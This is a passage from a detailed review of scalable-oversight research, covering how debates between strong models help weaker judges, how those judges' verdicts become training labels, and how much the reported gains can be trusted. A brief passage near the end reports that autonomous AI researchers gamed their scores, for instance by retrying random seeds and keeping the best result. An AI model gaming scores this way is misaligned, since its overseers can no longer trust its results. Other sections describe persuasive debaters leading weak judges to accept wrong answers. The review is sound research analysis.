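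More recent prompted readers have the same trouble. Carro and colleagues had three small open models read debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and choose the true statement out of two. All three lost accuracy, but only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5% (slightly below chance), was statistically significant. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, are about as large as Lang and colleagues' weak model. Stronger debaters did not solve the problem for readers of this size, and the speeches may have been more persuasive on both sides. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, the prompted judges that gained nothing from debate often summarised the critic's claims instead of checking them.

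### Leaving the reader untrained on purpose

There is a case for not training the weak judge. Kenton and colleagues kept theirs frozen and contrasted this with Lang and colleagues' method, in which the weak supervisor trains on text that the strong model wrote. They treat the frozen judge as trusted and rely on the debate to make its verdicts more accurate. A frozen judge also needs no true labels, and people will most want this kind of supervision where they have no true labels.

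But a frozen judge can limit how much good arguments help. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used true labels to train a critic in two ways. When they rewarded it for judging solutions correctly itself, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They did not establish why, but suggested that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that its first assessment was too hard to change.

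The reader learns how much to trust arguments from a particular set of questions and debaters, which limits how well that trust transfers to others. Lang and colleagues test the easiest kind of transfer. The two halves come from the same dataset, and the same model writes both sets of debates from the same prompts, so an argument that deserves 60% trust in the first half deserves about 60% in the second. A person supervising a more capable system would know the answers to some questions and need help with others that would probably be harder. False arguments may well be more convincing on the harder questions, in which case the reader would trust arguments too much.

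In 2023, Radhakrishnan proposed a way to test whether a judge's skill at reading arguments carries over to new tasks. Researchers would train the judge on tasks with known answers, freeze it, and continue training the debaters against it on a new task. If the judge's verdicts became reliable on the new task, its skill would have carried over. Lang and colleagues trained a new set of readers for each of their four datasets and did not use a reader trained on one dataset to label another.

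## When a weaker reader gains from a stronger model's arguments

Lang and colleagues measured the debates only by their effect on the student. Other researchers have measured directly how much a debate helps its reader. They have a strong model argue and a weaker model or a person give a verdict, then compare the verdict with the known answer. Most of these judges only follow a prompt, whereas Lang and colleagues trained Qwen-7B on true labels.

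### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The largest gains come from experiments in which the debaters have read something that the judge has not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. For each question, two copies of a strong model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds, in speeches of at most 150 words. The judge saw only the speeches, with software marking every quotation that appeared in the story.

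| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The unaided model judge did no better than guessing between the two answers. Debate raised its score more than half of the way to 92.5%, the score of a model judge that read the story itself.

Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive, by generating up to 16 versions of each speech and keeping the one that a model standing in for the judge preferred. This made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultation, because the selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one.

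The human judges had a good sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Someone labelling data from such debates could discard the low-confidence items and keep a smaller, more accurate set.

These gains depend on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell. Qwen-7B, by contrast, sees the whole item and lacks only some of Qwen-14B's knowledge and skill.

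### Debates about a question the judge can see in full

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models of different strengths as judges. On three tasks, only the debaters could see the source article. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

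Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. That is a low bar, because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, with nobody to contradict it. For labelling, the comparison that matters is with the judge's own unaided answer. Here the results were mixed on the text questions where nothing was hidden:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without the debate.
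- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with it.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse with it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to gain much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing because they came from an equally strong model. They suspected that giving the readers some training in judging debates would produce a clearer gain. Lang and colleagues later gave their readers such training.

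They also tested letting the strong model choose its own side, as it would when answering real questions. A consultant that chose its own answer was right on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, and the judge was about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. When the consultant faced an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. That trade-off is worth considering for labels, because the student is most likely to already share the strong model's own mistakes.

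Early results on programming were worse. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. In some of their debates, two models each wrote a program and defended it. When both programs were wrong, a GPT-5-nano judge gave the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after two separate consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako thought that the judge saw two confident opponents and concluded that one must be right. This mistake can't happen in the format of Lang and colleagues, where the sides are "correct" and "incorrect", so one is always right.

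The researchers later attributed much of this to the programming benchmark. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed its 1,140 original tasks, they flagged problems in 646, most often an ambiguous specification or a faulty test. Such problems can cause a correct program to be marked wrong, and the judge's approval of it then counts as an error. Faulty tests do not explain the results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, where showing the judge only the answers worked as well as the best format with speeches.

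### A critic that is free to agree

For their May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with more reliable answer keys. They used 976 problems from CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming problems with hidden tests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model has to work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another, then produce the exact output for a new grid.

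The proposer and the critic are copies of the same model. After the critic agrees or disagrees with the proposer's solution, both speak for two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution alone. Because the proposer chose that solution itself, this is a stronger baseline than the one Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used for their main comparison.

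Most of the proposers' solutions were right, so a judge could get a high accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores the two verdicts separately. For each verdict,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "correct", a hit is a right solution that the judge approves, a false alarm is a wrong solution that it approves, and a miss is a right solution that it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". For example, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.8% of the puzzles as a proposer. A judge that approved all its solutions would be 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.378, because its F1 would be 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

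The table gives the results for the five pairings of debater and judge, in hundredths of macro-F1 ("points"). The critic's lead is its own macro-F1 minus that of a judge who sees only the solution. The leads in the first three rows are rough calculations from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues published.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Critic's lead over the judge | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
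|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | about +19 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | about +18 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | about +12 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | slightly negative | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +0.7 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. The experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three points for gpt-oss and five for the small Qwen judge. The puzzle estimates are also imprecise because there are only 120 puzzles. The 95% interval for the Gemini pairing runs from 6 to 23 points.

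The first gain in the table is probably too large. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before ruling. With a shorter prompt that dropped these instructions, the same judge scored 0.774 on consultancy, up from 0.692, while its debate score barely changed. The gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider more reliable. They did not rerun the puzzles with the shorter prompt, so those gains could also be too large.

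In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the post presenting the work, a reader raised a different worry. Macro-F1 also favours a judge whose verdicts are balanced, even if it is guessing, so debate might win only by making the judge approve less often. The researchers calculated that, at the approval rates they saw on the large Qwen pairing, guessing would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about one point. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points on that pairing and by about 11 on each of the puzzle pairings.

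Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. As a share of all questions, false approvals fell by 7.3 percentage points for the large Qwen pairing, 10.0 for Gemini and 9.2 for Opus, while wrongful rejections changed little. Only about a quarter of the large Qwen model's programs were wrong, so the 7.3-point drop means its judge went from approving roughly 60% of the wrong programs to approving a third of them.

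Elasky and colleagues care most about false approvals because they have reinforcement learning in mind, where a false approval rewards flawed reasoning and a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. A student trained on "correct" and "incorrect" labels, as in Lang and colleagues' method, learns from both kinds of error. False approvals may still do more harm, because a judge that keeps approving the same kind of plausible mistake gives the student a pattern to copy.

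### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings by two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says.

The first condition is stricter than it sounds because a critic can be better at checking solutions than producing them and still offer nothing new, if the judge can already classify the solutions just as well. Every strong model in the study was better at checking than producing, including the two whose debates did not help.

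The researchers tested this by having Qwen3.5-122B, instead of the 35B model, judge the same debates between copies of itself. The larger judge scored 0.805 on consultancy, against 0.692 for the smaller one, but the two scored almost the same on debate, at 0.837 and 0.833. The gain from debate over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the shorter prompt, it fell to 1.9 and was no longer statistically significant.

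For the second condition, Claude Opus read samples of the judges' responses and marked whether each judge had done its own work, for instance by tracing the program or rederiving the rule of a puzzle. The rates in the table cover only correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did its own work in 82% of these after a consultancy, 31% after a debate, and 16% when it saw only the solution and the critic's first statement. No person checked these markings, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop is far larger than the sampling error.

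One debate was about a program meant to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge ran the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge wrote its own test with three nodes and a total below 5, saw that the program's tree had the wrong total, and rejected the program.

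In the other debate, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program fails when its input is 0, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge replied with a table in which the program handles 0 as a special case, though the program contains no such case, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

A judge that does its own work can still be wrong. In one debate, the program was correct and both debaters said so, but the large Qwen judge invented a bug that the preceding line of code rules out. Elasky and colleagues think the instruction to construct an independent test encouraged such inventions, so they tried the shorter prompt.

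The evidence is also less direct for the second condition than for the first. Both conditions fail on the same two pairings, so the study can't show whether a judge that checks would gain from a critic no better than itself, or whether a judge that doesn't check would gain from a much better critic. The three successful pairings involve the most capable models, and a more capable judge may check more.

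It is also unclear how much the judge's checking adds. In all three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critic came within about three points of the critic's own score. The researchers wrote in their post that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping". The large Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it classifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The gap does not prove that the critic misled the judge, since critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would do badly alone. A fair test would compare the judge's verdicts on those problems with and without the critic.

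If the judge mostly adopts the critic's verdict, the labels are close to what the strong model would have given directly. They may be more accurate, but they are less of an independent check on that model.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers another way to help judges that struggle with conflicting arguments. Two strong models work through their disagreement step by step towards a shared answer, instead of attacking each other. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the speakers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, but the two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper's explanation is that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed answer than to settle a dispute. This fits the gpt-oss result, but weak judges may also be the least able to notice when two strong models have agreed on something false.

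### One critique or a full debate

A debate costs more to generate than a consultancy, so Elasky and colleagues tested whether the rebuttals were useful by showing the judge only the solution and the critic's first statement. On the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict as after the full debate on 94% to 99% of the questions, and the scores were statistically indistinguishable. For the large Qwen pairing, the single critique cost about 2 cents per problem, the full debate about 6, and consultancy, which did worse, between 3 and 4.

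More text from one side did not help either. A preliminary test on the two Qwen code pairings added a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own program. Compared with having a single consultant, the judge gained 2.1 points with the large pair, which could be chance and is far less than debate's gain. With the small pair, the judge lost 5.6 points, a significant drop.

The single-critique result suggests that Lang and colleagues' debates could use less compute by dropping the third speech and giving the small model one statement for and one against.

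Rebuttals do seem to matter when researchers train models against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning on mathematics with a deliberately weakened judge. The judge stayed reliable longest when the solver could reply to the critic, less long with a critique alone, and least with no critic at all. With the reply, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge with a critique alone. Arcadia Alignment, which selected the best of many answers instead of training, found that a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. In both cases the answers are trained or selected to win the judge over, and more rounds make it harder for a bad answer to succeed. Lang and colleagues' debaters are not trained or selected this way, so the single-critique result is the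 better guide for their kind of labelling.

### The maths results and the right baseline

*When does debate help a weak judge?* added three pairings on competition mathematics in June 2026 and reports that debate beat consultancy on two of them. The judge's scores look different when compared with those of a judge that sees only the solution.

| Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
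|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Consultancy lowered the judge's score on all three pairings. The researchers read transcripts and found that a full defence of the solution often persuaded the judge to accept a wrong answer. Debate beats consultancy here partly because consultancy is harmful. Compared with a judge that only reads the solution, a full debate raised the score for the large Qwen pairing, left it unchanged for gpt-oss, and lowered it by five points for the small Qwen judge.

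For labelling, the relevant baseline is "solution only", because a weak supervisor can always label the data without seeing any arguments. Compared with that baseline, debate clearly helped in four of the eight pairings: both puzzle pairings, and the large Qwen pairing on code and on mathematics.

Mathematics may also be an unfair test of a critic. Elasky and colleagues left it out because the answer key gives only the final number. A solution can reach the right number through a faulty step, and a critic that exposes that step then counts as wrong.

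### Measuring the gap before labelling

Elasky and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to label data with debate first measure how much better the strong model is than the weak one at judging answers, using a small labelled sample of the same kind of data. Each model marks every proposed answer as correct or incorrect, the weak model without help, and the researcher compares both sets of marks with the true labels. If the strong model is no better, the debates are unlikely to be worth generating. If it is better, the researcher should read some of the weak model's verdicts on debates to see whether it tests the debaters' claims or repeats them.

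The sample can't be very small, because even with close to a thousand problems, Elasky and colleagues could reliably detect only gains of about three to five points or more. A few hundred labelled items would be enough to detect a lead like the large Qwen critic's, but could easily be too few to detect a lead of a few points.

Lang and colleagues could have run this check, since half of each dataset has true labels. They trained Qwen-7B on the task but not the Qwen-14B debaters, so the debaters' lead over Qwen-7B may have been small or even negative. That would fit the tiny gain from a single debate-trained reader. Elasky and colleagues warn that their measure does not apply directly to debates with assigned sides, where the reader never learns the critic's own opinion.

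The check works only if the labelled sample resembles the data that needs labels, because the critic's lead could be larger or smaller on harder questions. The evidence so far comes from programs, puzzles and mathematics problems with definite answers. The judge and critic always came from the same developer and usually from the same model family, so they may share blind spots that a judge from another developer would not have. Elasky and colleagues do not know whether a critic would help as much with a research proposal or a piece of writing, where even a careful judge may have no way to test an objection.

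They also trained no model on the judge's verdicts, so a 14-point gain in the judge's macro-F1 does not show how much a student would improve.

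## Training the strong student, and how large the reported gains are

The weak models read the debates about the second half of the data, and their averaged probabilities become the strong student's training labels. Lang and colleagues take a fresh copy of pretrained Qwen-14B, add the same kind of classification head as the weak models have, and train it on these labels. Training makes two passes over up to 10,000 items, in batches of 32, and does not use the items' true labels.

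Let p be the average of the four weak models' probabilities for an item x, and S(x) the student's own estimate that the proposed answer is correct. The loss for that item is

−p log S(x) − (1 − p) log(1 − S(x))

which is lowest when S(x) = p. If the four weak models give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, then p is 0.65, and training pulls the student towards 0.65 on that item. Nothing in the loss refers to the correct answer, so the student can beat its labels only by failing to match them exactly.

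The student probably sees each item without the debate transcript, though the paper doesn't say so explicitly. The paper describes adding transcripts to the weak models' input and describes the student only as a model trained on the resulting labels. The method is otherwise the standard weak-to-strong pipeline, and a student trained on transcripts would need a new debate for every test question. If the student did read debates during the test, it would have help that the baselines lacked, and its score would be a poor measure of the labels' quality.

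### Three baselines without debate

Lang and colleagues compare their student with three others, all trained on labels from a Qwen-7B that was not given any debates. One uses the loss above, which is plain weak-to-strong training. The other two change the loss to give more weight to the student's own predictions.

The confidence loss comes from Burns and colleagues. It replaces the weak label w with a mixture:

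target = (1 − α) · w + α · s

Here s is 1 if the student currently leans towards "correct" and 0 if it leans towards "incorrect", and α rises to about 0.5 early in training. Suppose the weak label is 0.3 and the student's estimate is 0.8. Plain training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student can keep disagreeing with the label. Burns and colleagues set the threshold for s so that exactly half of each batch counts as "correct". This uses the fact that about half the answers are right.

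The product loss instead multiplies the two probabilities for each label. In the same example, "correct" gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and "incorrect" gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a target of 0.63 for "correct".

The table gives test accuracy in percent, with PGR in brackets. The four middle columns are the students.

| Dataset | Weak model, no debate | Plain training | Confidence loss | Product loss | Debate labels | Strong ceiling |
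|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 (44.1) | 91.4 (41.2) | 91.6 (47.1) | 92.6 (76.5) | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 (51.3) | 88.2 (56.4) | 88.1 (53.8) | 88.7 (69.2) | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 (30.4) | 87.9 (17.4) | 88.1 (26.1) | 88.8 (56.5) | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 (35.0) | 49.5 (35.0) | 49.2 (20.0) | 50.2 (70.0) | 50.8 |

The student trained on debate labels comes first on all four datasets, and most of its lead comes from averaging the weak models.

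In Lang and colleagues' results, the two modified losses did slightly worse than plain training on average. They did better in three of the eight comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one, although the paper says they generally give a modest boost. This fits the results of Burns and colleagues, whose confidence loss helped greatly only when the student was much larger than its supervisor. When EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with an 8-billion-parameter student, it did better than plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

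The debate method beat three baselines that performed almost identically at this scale. Lang and colleagues did not combine debate labels with the confidence loss, but the two could be combined because debate changes the labels and the loss changes how the student learns from them.

### Small gains, large percentages

On SciQ, the student trained on debate labels scored 2.6 points above the weak model. The ceiling is 3.4 points above the weak model, so the PGR is 2.6/3.4, or 76.5%. The plainly trained student scored 1.5 points above the weak model, for a PGR of 1.5/3.4, or 44.1%. The 32-point difference in PGR comes from a 1.1-point difference in accuracy, or 926 right answers instead of 915 on a test of 1,000 questions.

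The gains on the other datasets are smaller, at 0.7 points on BoolQ and AnthropicHH and 0.6 on CosmosQA. They look large as PGR because the weak model's accuracy is so close to the ceiling. The gap is 3.9 points on BoolQ, 3.4 on SciQ, 2.3 on CosmosQA and 2.0 on AnthropicHH, so a tenth of a point of accuracy changes PGR by between 2.6 and 5 points. The published PGRs exactly match the values calculated from the rounded accuracies, and on CosmosQA the rounding alone could have moved the result by about 4 points in either direction.

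The student trained on debate labels makes about 13% fewer mistakes than the plain student on SciQ, 6% fewer on BoolQ and 5% fewer on CosmosQA.

AnthropicHH should be left out because even its ceiling of 50.8% can't be distinguished from guessing. With 8,500 test items, a score near 50% has a standard error of about half a point. The weak model scored below 50%, so the reported PGR of 70% is a share of the gap between two models that can't do the task.

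The likely cause is how the dataset is turned into a yes-or-no task. AnthropicHH records which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. The code that Burns and colleagues released picks one of the two at random, shows the model only that reply, and asks whether it was the preferred one. But the answer also depends on the other reply, since a good reply may have lost to a better one. Lang and colleagues prepared their data with a version of this code, so their models, including the debaters, probably never saw the other reply. In their own reward-modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues scored both replies and compared the scores.

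PGR can also be unreliable when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is real but narrow. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), which used pairs such as Llama 2 7B and 13B, treats the measure as invalid whenever the weak model beats the ceiling. *EnsemW2S* (2025) reports a PGR above 100% for two neighbouring sizes of GPT-2 and counts it as a success for its method. That may be right, but when the models are this close in ability, a ceiling model that scored low by chance would produce the same figure.

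### Whether chance could explain the gains

Lang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs. They write that their method "significantly outperforms" every baseline but give no statistical test. The size of the test sets is a starting point for estimating how much the figures could vary by chance.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) is a follow-up by the same researchers that uses the same kind of data preparation and reports accuracies to two decimals. In its main results, every SciQ accuracy is an exact multiple of 0.1, which fits a test set of 1,000 items. The CosmosQA accuracies fit a test set of 2,985 items, and BoolQ's test set is also about 3,000 items.

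Both students presumably answered the same test questions, so only the questions that exactly one of them got right can affect the difference between their scores. If these make up a fraction d of n questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). The paper doesn't report d, but it might plausibly be 3% to 5% for two models of similar accuracy trained on overlapping information. If the students had instead taken separate tests of 1,000 questions each, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, which is more than the whole gain on SciQ.

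| Test items | Separate tests | Same items, d = 5% | Same items, d = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The table shows the standard error, in points, of the difference for students that are about 92% accurate. A result usually counts as statistically significant when it is at least twice its standard error. All three gains nearly or just reach that threshold at d = 3%, but none does at d = 5%.

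Combined, the three gains are about 2.7 standard errors from zero at d = 5% and nearly 2 at d = 10%. A lucky draw of test questions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although no single dataset would be convincing alone.

This calculation leaves out the variation between training runs. A repeated run would use different debates, put different items in each half and show them to the models in a different order. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained a similar model, Qwen3-14B, three times on the same mathematics data with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the final scores between runs was 0.2 points on one mathematics benchmark, 0.4 on MMLU-Pro and 1.6 on a test of following instructions. Those models write out long answers, which probably makes their scores less stable than a classifier's. But a standard deviation of 0.4 in each run would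 give the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 points, as much as the entire CosmosQA gain.

*A Unified Per-Token Gating Family for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sensibly treats one run per setting as enough to count how often a method wins, but not to support claims about any particular gap. For its most important comparisons, it therefore reports retraining both methods with three seeds and comparing them seed by seed. By that standard, Lang and colleagues' results support only the claim that debate labels won on all three datasets where the task could be learned, which would happen by chance one time in eight if the labels made no difference.

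The code's notes also include a warning that it is not well tested, and they report results similar to the original paper's "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds". Lang and colleagues used the code with a small gap and do not mention seeds. Its evaluation function also prints a standard error next to every accuracy.

On each dataset, the three baselines score within 0.2 to 0.3 points of each other, and the debate student beats the best of them by 1.0 points on SciQ, 0.5 on BoolQ and 0.6 on CosmosQA. These gains are larger than the differences between baselines, which is some evidence that they aren't just noise. However, the baselines probably all learned from the same weak model's labels, so their closeness doesn't show how much a new weak model would change the scores.

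Lang and colleagues also compared the test accuracy of several debate lengths and several numbers of weak models on SciQ and AnthropicHH, and they mention no separate validation set. If those comparisons influenced the final settings, the SciQ score is partly the best of several attempts. The comparisons did not include BoolQ and CosmosQA, and the gains on those datasets are smaller. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against the true labels many times during development, but they held back their largest model and about half of the language datasets until the end.

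Other researchers have read gains of this size more cautiously. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the technical account of Anthropic's experiment with autonomous AI researchers. The best configuration on Claude Sonnet 4 improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which they considered within the noise. They also report that the AI researchers gamed their scores in several ways, including by trying random seeds repeatedly and picking the best.

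### Better labels, or a student that learns more from them

Even if the gains are real, the paper does not show how debate produced them. Debate may have made the labels more accurate, or it may have left their accuracy about the same but made it easier to learn the right answers from them.

Lang and colleagues measure every PGR from the accuracy of the Qwen-7B that saw no debate. This is reasonable for comparing methods, because with a fixed starting point PGR ranks the students exactly as their accuracy does. But the supervisor in the debate method is a group of four weak models that have read debates, and the paper never gives the group's accuracy. The positive PGRs therefore don't show that the student trained on debate labels beat its supervisor, although Lang and colleagues conclude from them that students consistently beat their weak supervisors.

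The SciQ student's PGR could be very different if it were measured from its own supervisor's accuracy, which is unreported. The table shows what the PGR would be for four possible values of that accuracy.

| Supervisor's accuracy | Student's PGR from there |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76% |
| 91% | 67% |
| 92% | 43% |
| 93% | −100% |

If the supervisor was 92% accurate, the student recovered about the same share of the remaining gap as the plainly trained student did, so debate would have improved the labels without changing how well the student generalized. If the supervisor was 90% accurate, the labels contained as many mistakes as before, and the student must have been less likely to learn them. If the supervisor was 93% accurate, the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. Training it would still be useful because it can answer without a debate, but the training would compress the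 group of weak models into one model with some loss of accuracy.

Other work suggests that better labels don't always produce better students. In *EnsemW2S*, combining weak models made the labels more accurate, but the student didn't improve when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 and the student was one of the largest models. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong students overfit to wrong labels in mathematics. Simply removing those labels can leave a worse set of questions, and the student then generalizes poorly to hard ones.

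Measuring the labels' accuracy would have been easy, because the weak models had already labelled the second half of the data and its true labels were available. This would also have been more precise than testing the student, because there are many more labelled items than test questions. With 10,000 items and d at 5%, the difference between the debate labels and the plain labels would have a standard error of about 0.2 points, compared with 0.7 for the difference between the two students on SciQ's test set. The same data could be used to check whether the probabilities had become better calibrated.

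If the debate labels turned out to be more accurate, a further experiment could test whether accuracy explains the student's gain. Researchers could correct randomly chosen mistakes in the plain labels until both sets were equally accurate, then train a student on the corrected labels. If this student matched the one trained on debate labels, accuracy would be enough to explain the gain. If it did worse, the kinds of mistakes would matter too.

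Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agrees with its supervisor on items where the supervisor is wrong. Plainly trained students agreed with the supervisor's labels more often than those labels were right, so the students must have copied some of the errors. Larger students copied fewer of them, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. If debate makes labels easier to learn from, students trained on debate labels should copy a smaller share of their supervisor's mistakes than plainly trained students do.

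Reporting both the judge's accuracy and the trained model's accuracy is practical. Kenton and colleagues tracked both in their reinforcement learning experiments, so they could connect improvements in the model to improvements in the supervision.

### A narrow gap, and what later work adds

Lang and colleagues note that their weak and strong models differ only in size, whereas future models may also be better at reasoning and planning than the people or models supervising them. They acknowledge that the gap between 7 billion and 14 billion parameters is not large and suggest repeating the experiment with a stronger model such as Qwen2-72B. They also note that the method takes a lot of compute.

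The size difference between Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B is small compared with the range in the original experiments. EleutherAI estimates that training compute grows roughly with the square of a model's parameter count, which would put Qwen-14B at about four times the compute of Qwen-7B. The models that Burns and colleagues used covered a ten-million-fold range of compute.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also tests a wider gap by keeping the same student and replacing the Qwen-7B supervisor with GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. For this test it drops AnthropicHH and reports the gap between supervisor and ceiling on the other three datasets.

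| Supervisor of Qwen-14B | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 9.6 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen-7B (debate paper) | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

An error of one point in the student's SciQ accuracy changes the PGR by 3.5 points when GPT-2 is the supervisor and by 29 points when Qwen-7B is.

The modified losses also start to matter when the gap between supervisor and student is this large. On SciQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the confidence loss raised the student's accuracy from 77.9% to 82.2%, a larger gain than any that debate produced. On BoolQ it lowered the student's accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2%, below GPT-2's own. Debate has therefore been compared with the confidence loss only in settings where that loss helps little, and debate's advantage might shrink or disappear where the loss helps more.

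The follow-up by Lang and colleagues doesn't use debate. Instead, the strong model trains on its own answer when it seems to know the answer, and on weak labels otherwise. GPT-2 couldn't have read a debate, but testing debate with Qwen-1.8B would have been more interesting. Qwen-1.8B is about eight times smaller than the debaters and leaves a gap of around ten points on all three datasets. It would also learn to read transcripts from true labels, unlike the similar model that Sang and colleagues used. A gain of a few points from debate in this setup would be much easier to distinguish from noise.

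The later experiments closest to the whole pipeline each differ from it in an important way. Elasky and colleagues trained no student on their judges' verdicts. Wen and colleagues trained students and tuned four earlier methods, including critic training, in which the strong model is trained with reinforcement learning to write critiques that help the weak one label the data. The best of the four reached a PGR of 23% on chat preferences. Their weak model had only half a billion parameters, and part of their test came from datasets that the student had not trained on, so the low figure doesn't contradict the results of Lang and colleagues. But given this figure, it isn't safe to expect a PGR of 57% to 77% from a strong model's arguments when the gap between the models is wide and the test is harder.

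## Combining several weak models trained on different debates

For k copies of Qwen-7B, W₁ to Wₖ, where model i reads the transcript tᵢ about item x, the averaged label that the student trains on is

p(x) = [W₁(x, t₁) + W₂(x, t₂) + … + Wₖ(x, tₖ)] / k

Lang and colleagues built groups of four weak models (k = 4) in two ways. In a debate ensemble, each model trains on its own transcripts, which the debaters generated with a different random seed. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all the models train on the same transcripts and differ only in their training seed, which affects details such as the order of the training items.

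Suppose, with invented numbers, that Qwen-14B debates the electromagnet question four times. In one debate, nobody answers the false claim that the magnet is too weak, and in the other three the defender mentions scrapyard cranes. A debate ensemble, in which each model reads a different debate, might return 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which average to 0.7 and give the right label. If all four models in a fine-tuning ensemble read the first debate, they might return 0.4, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.4, which average to 0.4 and give the wrong label.

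### Where the gain comes from

The table gives the student's test accuracy for labels from each kind of supervisor. All but the first read debates.

| Dataset | One weak model, no debate | One weak model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Debate ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 91.5 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| BoolQ | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| CosmosQA | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
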